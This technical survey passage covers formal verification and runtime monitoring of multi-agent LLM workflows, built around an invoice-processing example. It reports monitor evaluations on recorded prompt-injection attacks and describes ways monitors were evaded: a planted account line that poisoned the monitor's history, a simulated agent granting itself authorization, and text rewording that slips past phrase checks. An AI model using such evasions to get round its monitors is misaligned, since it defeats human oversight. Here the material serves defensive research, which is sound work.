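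The benchmark has 48 tasks, most with three to seven agents. All 48 designs passed after at most four repairs. Thirty passed at the first attempt, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did. The models ranged from 30 to 7.7 million states, and the model checker TLC took less than a minute for each. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repair attempts. The nine tasks that used only locks all passed at the first attempt, so the difficulty seems to lie in messages combined with retries and branching.

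In the largest model, for example, seven agents write a survey paper. A data analyst handles one request from each of four researchers and then stops. When the reviewer then asks one researcher for revisions, that researcher sends the analyst new data and waits for figures that never arrive, while the reviewer waits for the researcher and the editor waits for the reviewer. TLC found this mistake in a run of 97 steps, which a person testing the system might never have come across. In the repaired model, the analyst stops only when every researcher has finished.

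TLC's search is exhaustive only within limits, such as three waiting messages per channel. For five of the hard tasks, Xia and colleagues raised this limit to five messages and then seven. Four of the tasks passed each time, and the other ran out of time at every setting. They sometimes got a model through the checker by simplifying its retries, so the proof for that model covers less than the original task.

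They do not check liveness, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft. They also do not check rules like R1 to R3, although TLC could test R3 if someone added it as an invariant.

### Thirty properties to check

A model checker needs a model of the system and a set of properties to check it against. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for a common arrangement in which a host agent splits a user's request into subtasks and hands them to other agents and tools. Sixteen concern the host and fourteen the stages of a subtask, such as ready, in progress, failed and completed.

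They use a branching temporal logic, in which $AG$ means "in every state of every run", $AF$ means "eventually, in every run", and $EF$ means "at some point in at least one run". Four of the properties, in simplified notation, are:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a response | $AG(\text{request} \rightarrow AF\;\text{response})$ |
| The host calls an agent or tool $e$ only if it has passed validation | $AG(\text{call}(e) \rightarrow \text{validated}(e))$ |
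| Subtask $i$ starts only when every subtask $p$ that it depends on is complete | $AG(\text{start}(i) \rightarrow \forall p:\ \text{completed}(p))$ |
| It is always possible to reach a response | $EF\;\text{response}$ |

The last formula is weaker than its description. It requires only that some run from the beginning reach a response, so a system that usually gets stuck could satisfy it. The formula for "always possible" is $AG\,EF\;\text{response}$.

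Allegrini and colleagues did not run a model checker, and the properties they list may contradict each other. One property requires every subtask that the host is dispatching to reach "in progress", while another requires a cancelled subtask to stay cancelled. If a user can cancel a subtask during dispatch, no system can satisfy both.

The rule about dependencies resembles R3 but does not replace it, because its formula doesn't include the invoice's version. In the run where the Checker reads the invoice, the Reader changes it, and the Checker then approves, the rule lets the Payer start because the Checker's subtask is complete. A general list like this is a useful starting point, but the company still has to write its own rules.

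### Does the code follow the design?

TraceFix also measured how much of a checked design survives in a running system. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified steps into its prompt and had a monitor reject any message or lock that the design did not include. The monitor did not check the order of the steps. The table compares this arrangement with three others, each tested in 432 simulated runs with GPT-5 mini:

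| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Design in the prompt, monitor checks channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Design in the prompt, no such monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator performs all coordination for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat, no locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The model checker TLC had found no deadlock in any of these designs, but agents that were given a design in their prompt and supervised by a monitor still got stuck in 8.8 percent of runs because they took permitted steps in the wrong order. Fewer runs got stuck with the mediator, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, and more than half of its runs missed an objective.

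Checking the design still helped. On 15 tasks with the same monitor, agents got stuck in 31.1 percent of runs with designs that had failed TLC and in 14.1 percent of runs with repaired designs. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's place in its sequence of steps so the monitor can reject steps taken out of order.

*Agentproof* (2026) instead extracts a model from the code of workflows written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. It turns each program into a graph of steps and checks properties such as whether a person must review the work between two sensitive actions. Checks take less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. Dead ends and missing human approvals were common among the 18 workflows examined. No one has to build the model by hand, which removes one source of error. But a graph of steps would show only that the Payer comes after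 the Checker. Testing R3 would also require the version numbers in the store.

Khan's timing detectors narrow the gap further, since some of the machine-checked proofs cover running programs.

### Watching one run

A monitor for a rule about the past does not have to keep the whole past. For each invoice, R3 needs two yes-or-no values, which the monitor updates at every event. $F$ means that the Checker has read the current text, and $V$ means that a valid approval exists:

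$$F_{\text{now}} = \text{read} \,\vee\, (F_{\text{before}} \wedge \neg\text{change})$$

$$V_{\text{now}} = (\text{approve} \wedge F_{\text{now}}) \,\vee\, (V_{\text{before}} \wedge \neg\text{change} \wedge \neg\text{reject})$$

These do the same work as the three-state automaton for R3. On one of the runs that the state search found, the values are:

| Event | $F$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| The Reader writes version 1 | no | no |
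| The Checker reads | yes | no |
| The Checker approves | yes | yes |
| The Reader writes version 2 | no | no |
| The Payer starts | no | no |

The Payer has started while $V$ is "no", so the monitor reports a violation.

### When no clock puts the events in order

The calculation assumes that events reach the monitor one at a time, in the order they happened. Events from agents on different machines may not have such an order. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of a software patch that passes its tests and then fails a later one. Another agent decides whether to merge the patch before the report of the failure arrives, so that agent can't take the failure into account.

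Causal Past Logic therefore evaluates a rule using only the events that could have influenced the agent making the decision. One event comes before another if the same agent did both in that order, if one is the sending of a message and the other its receipt, or if a chain of such steps links them. The expression $@A.x$ stands for the value of $x$ at the latest event of agent $A$ that is visible in this sense. For the Payer, R3 could become

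$$@\text{Checker}.\textit{approved} = @\text{Reader}.\textit{version}$$

Now suppose the company has two offices, each with its own copy of the store, and the copies exchange updates every few seconds. The Reader writes version 2 in one office while the Checker approves version 1 in the other. The Payer starts in the Checker's office before either write has reached the other copy. We can treat a write as sending a message and a read as receiving it.

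Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events by each agent it knows about, and passes it on with everything it sends. Counting only the events named here, the clocks are:

| Event | Reader's events | Checker's events | Payer's events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Reader writes version 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The Checker reads version 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Reader writes version 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
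| The Checker approves version 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The Payer starts | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One event came before another only if none of its counts is higher than the other's. The write of version 2 has the higher count for the Reader, and the approval has the higher count for the Checker, so neither came before the other. The office clocks can't establish an order either if they may differ by more than the time between the two writes.

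The Payer knows of one event by the Reader, so the latest version visible to it is 1. The approved version is also 1, so the monitor allows the payment. If the Payer had learned of version 2 first, the monitor would have refused. Bollig proved that the monitor's answer always matches the formula's truth value at that event, and the main argument was checked in Lean. The theorem concerns only what the Payer could know, not whether a newer invoice existed.

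An auditor who later collects the logs from both offices cannot tell whether version 2 was written before or after the Payer started. The run obeyed R3 only if the write came after the start. Both orders fit the records, so the verdict is "undetermined". The phrase "as it now stands" has a definite meaning only if one component, such as a shared store with one main copy, puts changes, approvals and starts in a single order.

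The monitor adds little overhead for a small team. In the code-review example, with four agents, it took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a synthetic test with 32 agents, it added 17 kilobytes.

### Monitors with nothing to remember

A monitor's advantage over a simple rule is that it remembers earlier events, so it helps only if the trace contains earlier events that matter. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing recordings of attacks contain such events. They used runs from AgentDojo and 483 attacks from STAC, a collection in which each attack is a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually. They replayed these through MonPoly, an established monitor whose rules can refer to data, such as "for every payee", and to time limits. No agent ran during the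 study, so the results show when the monitor would have raised an alarm, not whether it would have stopped an attack.

They wrote five rules, which require an earlier approval for deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a setting.

| Recordings | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
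| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Temporal logic contributed little to these detections. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" was always true and the payment rule fired at every payment. A list of keywords such as "transfer" would have flagged the same runs. In the banking tasks, which often call for a payment, the rules fired on 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of runs without an attack.

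The recordings lacked the history that the rules referred to, so a better monitor would not have helped. Only 6 of the STAC chains had an explicit approval, and neither collection recorded times or changes of state. Three other programs, including one whose algorithm had been proved correct in Isabelle, flagged the same 347 STAC chains.

AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals even with better logging, because the user sends one message and then has no chance to approve anything the agent does. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which agents must ask for confirmation, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before a change. The rules could have been useful there, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect. Similarly, a log can't make up for a missing approval step in the invoice company's workflow.

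Even where approvals exist, guessing them from tool names is unreliable. Kekatos and colleagues at first searched for "ack" as a sign of an acknowledgement, but it matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. This and a similar error lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 70.1 to 61.6 percent.

The monitor raised fewer false alarms when a rule could use history in the trace. One version of the payment rule fired only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of runs without an attack, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70 percent. That comparison included only 25 attack-free runs, but across 700 such runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and by design could not add any.

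An attacker can also poison this history. The researchers planted one line that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary account entry, and the monitor then accepted the payee in 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the monitor trust an account number only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. A test without an attacker would not have shown any difference between the original monitor and the fixed one.

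They recommend that benchmarks record each event's time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient and source, how far that source can be trusted, identifiers for the approval and session, and the state before and after the event.

### Checking place, order and wording together

A monitor can check much more when it runs in a simulation that supplies the missing history. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same first author, describes simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply. The monitor checks where things and data may go, the order and timing of steps, and the content of free text. In one attack, an aircraft has a protective medical marking and an innocuous entry in its cargo field, but the accompanying text mentions ammunition. Flying it across the front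 line is therefore a violation, even though each call looked acceptable by itself.

The monitor tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result passes. The verdict is either "satisfied" or "violated", and it is provisional when it depends on the text check, which may be wrong.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of check | 78% | 0% |
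| Best pair of checks | 33% | 0% |
| All three, provisional violations go to a person | 11% | 0% |
| All three, provisional violations refused | 0% | 0% |
| Rule that looks at one call at a time | 67% | 33% |

The researchers tested only nine attacks and nine harmless runs in each of the two military settings, and they designed these around their own rules. Zero successes in nine attacks is compatible with a true success rate of almost 30 percent. The monitor also missed nothing in 400 randomized runs per setting, but these were variations on the same designs. The text check looks for a fixed list of phrases, so an attacker could reword the text to avoid it.

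This is consistent with the result on AgentDojo and STAC, because the simulation records authorizations, times and the state of the world, which the rules could refer to.

The failures in this study may be more useful to the invoice company than the success rates. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the location check. The agent could also grant itself an authorization and act on it, until the researchers made the monitor check who had issued each authorization. Every time limit is wrong if the log spreads the effects of a single call over several moments, so the researchers gave all the effects of a call the same timestamp.

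### What a shared store should log

For R1 to R3, the store should record every operation on the four fields and every start of an agent, including the attempts it refuses. The following table gives the least that each entry needs:

| Record | Rule | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The verified identity of the agent, with the operation and field | R1, R2, R3 | Whether the Checker or the Reader set the status |
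| Every read, with the fields it returned | R2 | Whether the Reader received bank details |
| The invoice's version before and after each change | R3 | Which text was current when the Payer started |
| The version named in each approval | R3 | Which text the Checker approved |
| The entry that caused each start | R3 | Whether an approval or a timer started the Payer |
| A sequence number that the store assigns | R3 | Whether a change came before or after the start |

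A clock time cannot replace the sequence number, because two entries can have the same time and clocks can be wrong. The company also needs times if it wants approvals to expire. If one commit changes several fields, those changes should share a sequence number, for the same reason that the effects of one call should share a timestamp.

With these entries, the monitor can check R1 and the direct form of R2 by searching for forbidden combinations of agent, operation and field. For R3, it traces each start back to its cause and checks that the cause is an approval by the Checker that names the current version. To find bank details that reached the Reader indirectly, for instance through the Checker's comments, the monitor would also need the sources of each entry. Even with those sources, it could identify only possible leaks, because noninterference compares two runs and a log describes only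 one.

PatchBoard's log already has much of this, but it stores only a fingerprint of what the agent saw, so an auditor testing R2 would also need the list of fields.

Like a reference monitor, the log must cover every route to the data and be out of the agents' reach. It should record the bank field's name but not its contents, because otherwise anyone who can read the log can read the bank details.

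## Can one proof cover any number of agents?

The search through the invoice team's states assumed one Reader. If mail piles up, the company may want five Readers, or a number that changes by the hour, but a result for one Reader may not hold for two. Suppose, as an invented example, that the store lets each Reader write a given invoice only once, and that the Payer starts whenever the status is "approved", even if the invoice has changed since the Checker approved it.

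With one Reader, R3 holds, because nobody can change the text once the Checker has read it. With two Readers, it fails:

1. Reader A writes €900.
2. The Checker reads the invoice and approves it.
3. Reader B, working from a second email, writes €9,000.
4. The Payer starts on an approval of the old text.

Adding Readers beyond two creates no new kind of violation. Any run that violates R3 contains a text that the Checker approved and a text by a different Reader that was current when the Payer started. Deleting the other Readers' writes, along with whatever the Checker did about those texts, leaves a run of the two-Reader team that still violates R3. So if R3 holds for two Readers, it holds for every larger number. A larger team can also repeat any run of the two-Reader team while its extra Readers stay idle, so any violation that is possible with two Readers is possible with more. The cutoff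 is therefore two, and a company that tested its team with only one Reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The cutoff depends on the rule as well as on the agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that write to a shared log. Each follows its own rules, but they exceed a joint budget of $100,000 by spending at the same moment. If each agent could instead spend $30,000 once, three agents would spend at most $90,000, but four could spend $120,000. Tests with only two or three agents would therefore miss the violation.

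### Why no method works for every system

Let $T(n)$ be a system with $n$ copies of an agent $T$ and a common environment, such as a store, and let $\varphi$ be the rule. The parameterised verification problem is to decide whether

$$\forall n \geq 1:\;\; T(n) \models \varphi$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". An ordinary model checker handles one value of $n$ at a time and so never finishes.

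No algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety rule holds for any number of agents, even if each agent has only finitely many states. Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar (2013), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems*, credit this result to a 1986 paper by Apt and Kozen. It holds because agents can serve as memory cells, so $n$ agents can carry out any computation that fits into $n$ cells. The rule could then be "the computation never finishes". An algorithm that could decide whether this rule holds for every $n$ could also decide whether any given program ever halts, which is impossible. Researchers therefore either restrict the systems they consider or accept methods that sometimes give no answer.

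### When a cutoff exists

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, call $c$ a cutoff for a rule if

$$T(c) \models \varphi \;\;\Leftrightarrow\;\; \forall n \geq c:\; T(n) \models \varphi$$

They found a class of systems in which the smallest cutoff is easy to determine. In these systems, all agents are copies of one template. At each step, either one agent acts alone or all of them take the same action together, and an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. The smallest cutoff is then the number of agents that the rule mentions. "A robot that has reached the goal area never leaves it" mentions one robot, so checking a system with one robot is enough. "A robot that has halted knows that any other robot is in the goal area" mentions two, so its smallest cutoff is two.

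The proof compares a small team with a large one. Removing the extra agents from a run of the large team leaves a valid run of the small team, because the extra agents could not influence the others. Adding extra agents that imitate agent 1 turns a run of the small team into a run of the large one, because the imitators are ready whenever all agents must act together. The rules may not use the phrase "at the next step", because a rule with that phrase can depend on how many agents there are.

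The saving is large. For the rule about two robots, an ordinary model checker had to cope with these numbers:

| Robots | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | $3.6 \times 10^{57}$ | 868 seconds |
| 90 | – | no result within an hour |

By the theorem, the first row settles the question for all the others.

The invoice team does not belong to this class. R3 mentions no particular Reader, yet its cutoff is two, because one Reader can overwrite what another wrote. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their agents cannot react differently to different actions of the environment, and reading a store requires this ability. Their later work allows a single agent to interact with the environment. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) report in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* that those larger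 classes have no guaranteed cutoff. The method for these classes tests whether a cutoff exists and stops without an answer if the test fails.

Some systems have no cutoff. Suppose that Checkers countersign in pairs, and that each can sign only once. An even number of Checkers can all finish, but with an odd number one is always left over, however large the team. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) studies agents that meet in pairs like this, and defines a cutoff as a number above which all the agents can always reach their final state. An algorithm can decide whether such a number exists. However, if one agent has a special role and the two sides of a meeting differ, the running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

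### Agents that join and leave during a run

All these results fix the number of agents for the length of a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, let it vary. A state of their model lists the agents present, each with an identity number and a local state, together with the state of the environment. There are three kinds of step:

- The agents present and the environment act together.
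- A new agent joins in the template's initial state, with an identity number that no agent has had before.
- An agent leaves, and its entry disappears.

An agent's reaction may depend on which actions the others took, but not on who took them or how many did. Any finite number of agents may join a run. The limit to finitely many agents doesn't matter for safety properties such as R1 to R3, because only finitely many agents can join before a violation occurs.

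The verification problem is undecidable here too. The proof uses the number of agents in a given state as a counter. These counters can drop at any moment because agents may leave, but even for a counting machine this unreliable, no algorithm can decide whether it always halts.

Kouvaros and colleagues found a "collective" class for which the problem is decidable. In this class, it makes no difference to an agent whether others take the same action as it does. They add two states to the template, "waiting" and "gone". Joining becomes a move from "waiting" to the initial state, and leaving becomes a move to "gone". This turns the open system into an ordinary one with a fixed number of agents, all of which start out waiting, and the two satisfy exactly the same rules. Joining and leaving therefore add little difficulty of their own. (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio (2015), in *Finite Abstractions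 for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, had already looked for conditions under which a finite model can replace an open system.)

Robot swarms often fit the collective class, but locks do not. If two Payers try to claim the same invoice, exactly one must succeed, so one Payer's success can depend on whether the other is trying too. A second class covers locks by allowing only one action at a time, which an agent performs alone, with the environment, or with everyone. The method is again partial for this class. It looks for a cutoff and checks that newcomers must wait for a step that everyone takes together. If both the search and the check succeed, it tests every team size up to the cutoff.

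The researchers built a tool, MCMAS-OP, and tried it on one example from each class. The model of robots on a track had 1.49 million states and took 30 seconds to build. The other example, a railway tunnel with a traffic light, had 45 states and took 0.002 seconds. The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, however many trains there are. The rule that a red light eventually turns green did not hold, because a train can leave the system while inside the tunnel. Similarly, a Payer that claims an invoice and then shuts down would leave the supplier unpaid without breaking any safety rule. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers the tool for download, along with one for security properties.

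### Many identical writers and one register

Among these models, the one Esparza and colleagues study is closest to a shared store. One leader and any number of identical contributors share a register, which holds a single value from a finite list. Each read or write takes effect at one instant, but after one participant reads, others can act before it writes. They ask whether a contributor can ever write a value that stands for an error. For the invoice team, the contributors would be the Readers, and the leader would be one program doing the work of both the Checker and the Payer.

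Identical copies make the problem easier. We can add to any run a contributor that imitates one of the others. The copy repeats each of the original's reads and writes just afterwards, with the same value, so the other agents read the same values as before. The copy can also delay its last write until any later moment. Once one Reader has written €9,000, an identical Reader may therefore write €9,000 at any later time, including just after the Checker has approved €900.

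There is therefore no need to track how many contributors there are or what each is doing, only which values they have already written and the order in which those values first appeared. If the register can hold any of $m$ values, then $m$ simulated contributors can stand in for any number of real ones. Each is assigned one value and behaves like an ordinary contributor until it first writes that value, after which it can write it again at any time. Esparza and colleagues prove that this substitution makes no difference to the leader.

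The problem's difficulty depends on the type of machine. A pushdown machine has finitely many states and a stack, like a program whose procedures call one another.

| Leader and contributors | Complexity |
|---|---|
| All finite-state | coNP-complete |
| One side finite-state, the other pushdown | coNP-complete |
| All pushdown | PSPACE-complete |
| Any programs (Turing machines), at most $k$ steps each | coNP-complete |

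In the coNP cases, every violation has a short description that a computer can check quickly but may take a very long time to find. A PSPACE problem needs only a moderate amount of memory but may also take a very long time to solve. These cases are hard even though the contributors have no names, because the team can still store and check a whole solution to a logical puzzle. The contributors propose values for each variable, the leader commits to one, and the contributors that read the commitment repeat it when the leader requests it.

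The last row of the table allows any program that runs for at most $k$ steps. The paper's formal definition counts only reads and writes as steps, but the limit has to cover internal computation too. Otherwise a program could compute forever without writing, and no algorithm could decide in general whether a program would ever write.

Checking a system can be easier when the number of agents is unlimited than when it is fixed, because the search for a violation can add agents as needed. Horn and Sangnier mention that checking liveness in this kind of shared-memory system is in NP when the number of processes is unlimited but PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder, when it is fixed.

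Much of this advantage disappears if contributors can read and write in a single step. The first contributor to read a message can then delete it in the same step, so no other contributor receives it. The leader can use such messages to give each contributor a name, so a copy of a contributor can no longer do what the original did. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard for finite-state machines and undecidable for pushdown machines.

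The repaired invoice store relies on single-step operations of this kind, since it compares the version and records the approval at one instant. But only the Checker and the Payer use them. The Readers only write, and if the store records "changed since approval" as a yes-or-no value, repeating a write has no further effect, so the copying argument still works. The complexity results in the table do not cover this case, where some agents use single-step operations and others only write. The copying argument would fail for Claude Code's shared task list, because two agents cannot claim the same task.

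### Searching backwards from a violation

Felli and colleagues avoid cutoffs. Their method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about things such as numbers and arrays can be true. An array with no fixed length holds the agents' states. The search works backward from a formula that describes the violation, and each round adds all states that can lead in one step to those already covered. The violation can happen if the formula ever includes an initial state, and it cannot happen if a round adds no new states before that.

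One branch of such a search for the two-Reader example would look like this:

| Steps back | What must be true | Readers involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Payer has started without a valid approval | none |
| 1 | The status is "approved", but the text has changed since | none |
| 2 | The approval is valid, and B has not written yet | B |
| 3 | The Checker has read the text but not approved it, and B has not written yet | B |
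| 4 | Nobody has read the text, and B has not written yet | B |
| 5 | There is no text, and neither A nor B has written yet | A and B |

The last row describes an initial state, so the violation is possible. The search adds each Reader when a step requires it, so nobody had to choose the number of Readers in advance. In the repaired design, where the store starts the Payer only on a valid approval, no step leads to row 0, and the search ends immediately.

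If any selection of agents may act at a step while the rest do nothing, every answer is correct and the search finds any violation that exists, but it may run forever on a safe system. If every agent that can act must act, a "safe" answer is still reliable, but a reported violation may be spurious because the search can lose track of some agents. The search is guaranteed to end if agents may do nothing at a step and every condition compares an agent's data only with constants, not with another agent's data. For example, "the text is unread" meets this requirement, but "the version the Checker remembers equals the version the Reader remembers" does not.

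The experiments suggest that the amount of computation depends far more on the number of kinds of agent than on the number of agents. In one example, any number of robots attack a position that a cannon defends, and the tool found a successful attack in 2.7 seconds. With three kinds of robot, it called the solver over 800,000 times, and with four kinds, 4 million times. Proving that a tunnel with priority trains and ordinary trains is safe took 6.7 seconds. With four kinds of ordinary train, the proof took 58 seconds, and a software limit prevented a test with six. Checking forty identical Readers would thus take no more computation than checking two, but forty Readers with separate descriptions would be too many to check.

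### Following information through a changing system

Cimatti, Stojic and Tonetta, in *Formal Specification and Verification of Dynamic Parametrized Architectures*, apply the same kind of search to systems whose components and connections can be added or removed. They ask whether information "can flow" from one component to another through a series of communications, with the system changing between them.

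In the main example, a database sends sensitive data to trusted servers, which send it on to clients. If an untrusted client connects to a server, the server becomes untrusted and the database stops sending to it. No arrangement has a complete path from the database to an untrusted client, so checking each arrangement by itself would find nothing wrong. But a server can receive the data while it is trusted, become untrusted, and then pass the data on to the untrusted client.

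The repaired version has a protected mode. The database sends data only in this mode, and a server can lose its trusted status only outside it. The specification contains no way to leave the mode, which is essential because a server could otherwise lose its trusted status while still holding the data. R2 has the same weakness. If the company turned a Checker into a Reader and kept its conversation history, the new Reader would have the bank details without having read them as a Reader.

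To find such routes, the method marks every component that may hold the information. Communication spreads the mark, and removing a component deletes it. The solver then looks for a run in which the mark reaches a forbidden component. The problem is undecidable in general, and the running times show how quickly it becomes hard in practice:

| Model | Safe version | Unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| Database, servers and clients | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
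| One messenger serving two groups | 1.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Two messengers serving three groups | no result in 1,000 seconds | 24.6 seconds |

Each group can have any number of members. A messenger connects to one member at a time, much as an Archivist might work for several teams in turn. In the safe version, the system must wipe the messenger's memory before the messenger serves another group. The tool could not complete a proof for even three groups, but it still found the leak in the unsafe version.

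A mark, like a label in Fides, shows only that information may have arrived. Cimatti and colleagues leave verifying noninterference in such systems to future work.

### Do language-model agents fit the assumptions?

Two Readers with different prompts, tools and conversation histories are not identical, even if they run on the same language model. A proof about identical agents can still cover them if it describes what the store lets them do rather than what they are likely to do. As in the earlier state search, the formal model can allow a Reader to make any permitted write at any time. It then treats all Readers with the same read and write contracts as identical, whatever their prompts, and the proof remains valid if the company changes the language model. The proof also holds if Readers behave randomly, because the copying argument requires only that a second Reader could act like the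 first, however unlikely that is.

For this to work, the store has to enforce every limit that the proof uses. In the opening example, the store allowed each Reader one write. If that limit were only an instruction in the prompt, the formal model would have to let a Reader write twice, and a single Reader could then do what previously took two. The cutoff would fall to one, and R3 would fail even for the smallest team.

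Differences in tools are more serious than differences in prompts. A Reader that can open the database from a command line can do things that the formal model of the store leaves out, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If the extra tool goes through the store's checks, the company can describe that Reader as another kind of agent. The methods of Kouvaros et al. and Felli et al. both extend to a fixed number of kinds.

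For R3, the formal model can meet the assumption of finitely many states, even though an invoice can contain any text and a language model's context has far too many possible states to list. R3 does not depend on the wording, so the formal model only has to include the two yes-or-no values that the monitor for R3 keeps for each invoice. This simplification works less well for a rule about content, such as "no comment reveals an account number", or for a rule about a running total, such as the budget.

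The methods also require a complete list of the kinds of agent before the run begins. PatchBoard's Architect writes new roles for each request, and an agent that can create others might give one a combination of rights that nobody modelled. A store can restore the assumption by accepting only roles from a fixed list and giving each new agent exactly the contracts of its role. (How rights spread through delegation is a separate problem.)

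### What recent work covers

Some research on language-model agents from 2025 and 2026 comes close to these methods. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* includes two studies that verify multi-agent systems, but both treat the system as a single thread, which leaves out the overlaps in time that let Reader B spoil Reader A's approval. The survey points to Khan's verified detector and a model checker for strategic logic as steps towards closing this gap. It also warns that long plans and large numbers of agents each make a system harder to verify, and that the two effects compound.

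*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known earlier work that connects classical multi-agent verification with language-model agents for checking negotiation protocols. Its method checks individual messages as the agents exchange them, rather than attempting a full proof, and is fast enough for a live system. In PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues' Lean proofs cover the memory interface, but the results about approvals shared among many users have been proved only on paper.

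*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes even verification as infeasible for all but the simplest models of systems with an unlimited number of components. It also describes how cutoffs can help in design. If the cutoff for a class of systems is known, software can construct a system that is correct up to that size, and it will be correct at every larger size too.

### A proof that never counts the agents

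If the store tests every operation, a simpler proof by induction is often possible, like the one for PatchBoard's schema. The store rejects any write to the status from an agent outside the Checker role, so no step by any agent can break R1. R1 therefore holds after any number of steps by any number of agents, and the proof needs no cutoff. The repaired form of R3 has a similar proof, because the store starts the Payer only if a valid approval exists at that instant.

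*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* argues for architectures in which every change to the shared state preserves the required invariants. In the budget example, if each agent checks the balance and then spends, two agents can both pass the check before either has spent anything. The store has to check the balance and record the spending in one step, and then total spending stays within the budget for any number of agents.

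Induction of this kind helps less when no single test can enforce the rule. A deadlock, for example, can result from steps that were each permitted. TraceFix's search for deadlocks covers only the number of agents in each design. Adding a fifth researcher to its survey-writing team would mean running the search again or proving a cutoff for researchers.

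## What must be checked again when an agent joins, leaves or is replaced?

If the store tests every operation that a rule depends on, as it does for R1, the proof still holds however the team changes. Other guarantees depend on what agents do between operations, or on which agents are present. Before adding a second Checker to handle a backlog of invoices, the company could search all the states of the larger team, but it would have to repeat the search for every later newcomer.

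### Checking a newcomer against the others' assumptions

Rely-guarantee reasoning avoids the repeated search. *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016) credits the method to Jones, who published it in the early 1980s. Each program has a rely condition, which describes the changes by others that it tolerates, and a guarantee condition, which describes the changes it makes itself. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) defines both as conditions on the states before and after a change, with a prime marking the later value. For example, $x' < x$ means the change lowers $x$.

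*Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) uses the example of several threads that find prime numbers by removing multiples from a set $s$. Each thread relies on $s' \subseteq s$, meaning that the others only remove numbers. So once a thread has removed 15, no other thread will put it back, however many are running.

For an invoice, let $x$ be the text, $n$ the version number and $a$ the approved version, if any. The central condition is that new text always gets a higher version number:

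$$V:\quad (x' = x \,\wedge\, n' = n) \;\vee\; n' > n$$

| Role | Changes by others that it tolerates | Changes it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Any | New text, always with a higher version number |
| Checker | Any that satisfy $V$ | Approvals of the current version, and rejections |
| Payer | Any that satisfy $V$, provided that new approvals name the current version and no other agent records a payment | Payments |

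The Checker can't assume that the version it read is still current, because the Reader may have added another. But $V$ lets it assume that if the version number is the same, so is the text. *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) calls such a property stable, because the changes that others may make cannot turn it from true to false. The store's comparison of version numbers works only because this property is stable.

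To combine the agents, we check that each one tolerates the changes every other one makes. The original team has three agents, so there are six comparisons. A second Checker adds six more, but four of them repeat comparisons already made for the first Checker. The other two both test whether a Checker tolerates another Checker's changes. It does, because a Checker never alters the text or the version number. The second Checker therefore requires one new comparison and any further Checkers require none, so the check, like a cutoff, covers any number of agents in the same role.

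If every agent has a different description, adding one to a team of 40 takes 80 comparisons, while redoing all of them would take 1,640. A new agent can fail a comparison even with an agent in the same role. A second Payer fails the comparison with the first because a Payer makes payments and does not tolerate payments by others. The company could admit the second Payer only if the store let one Payer claim each invoice in a single step.

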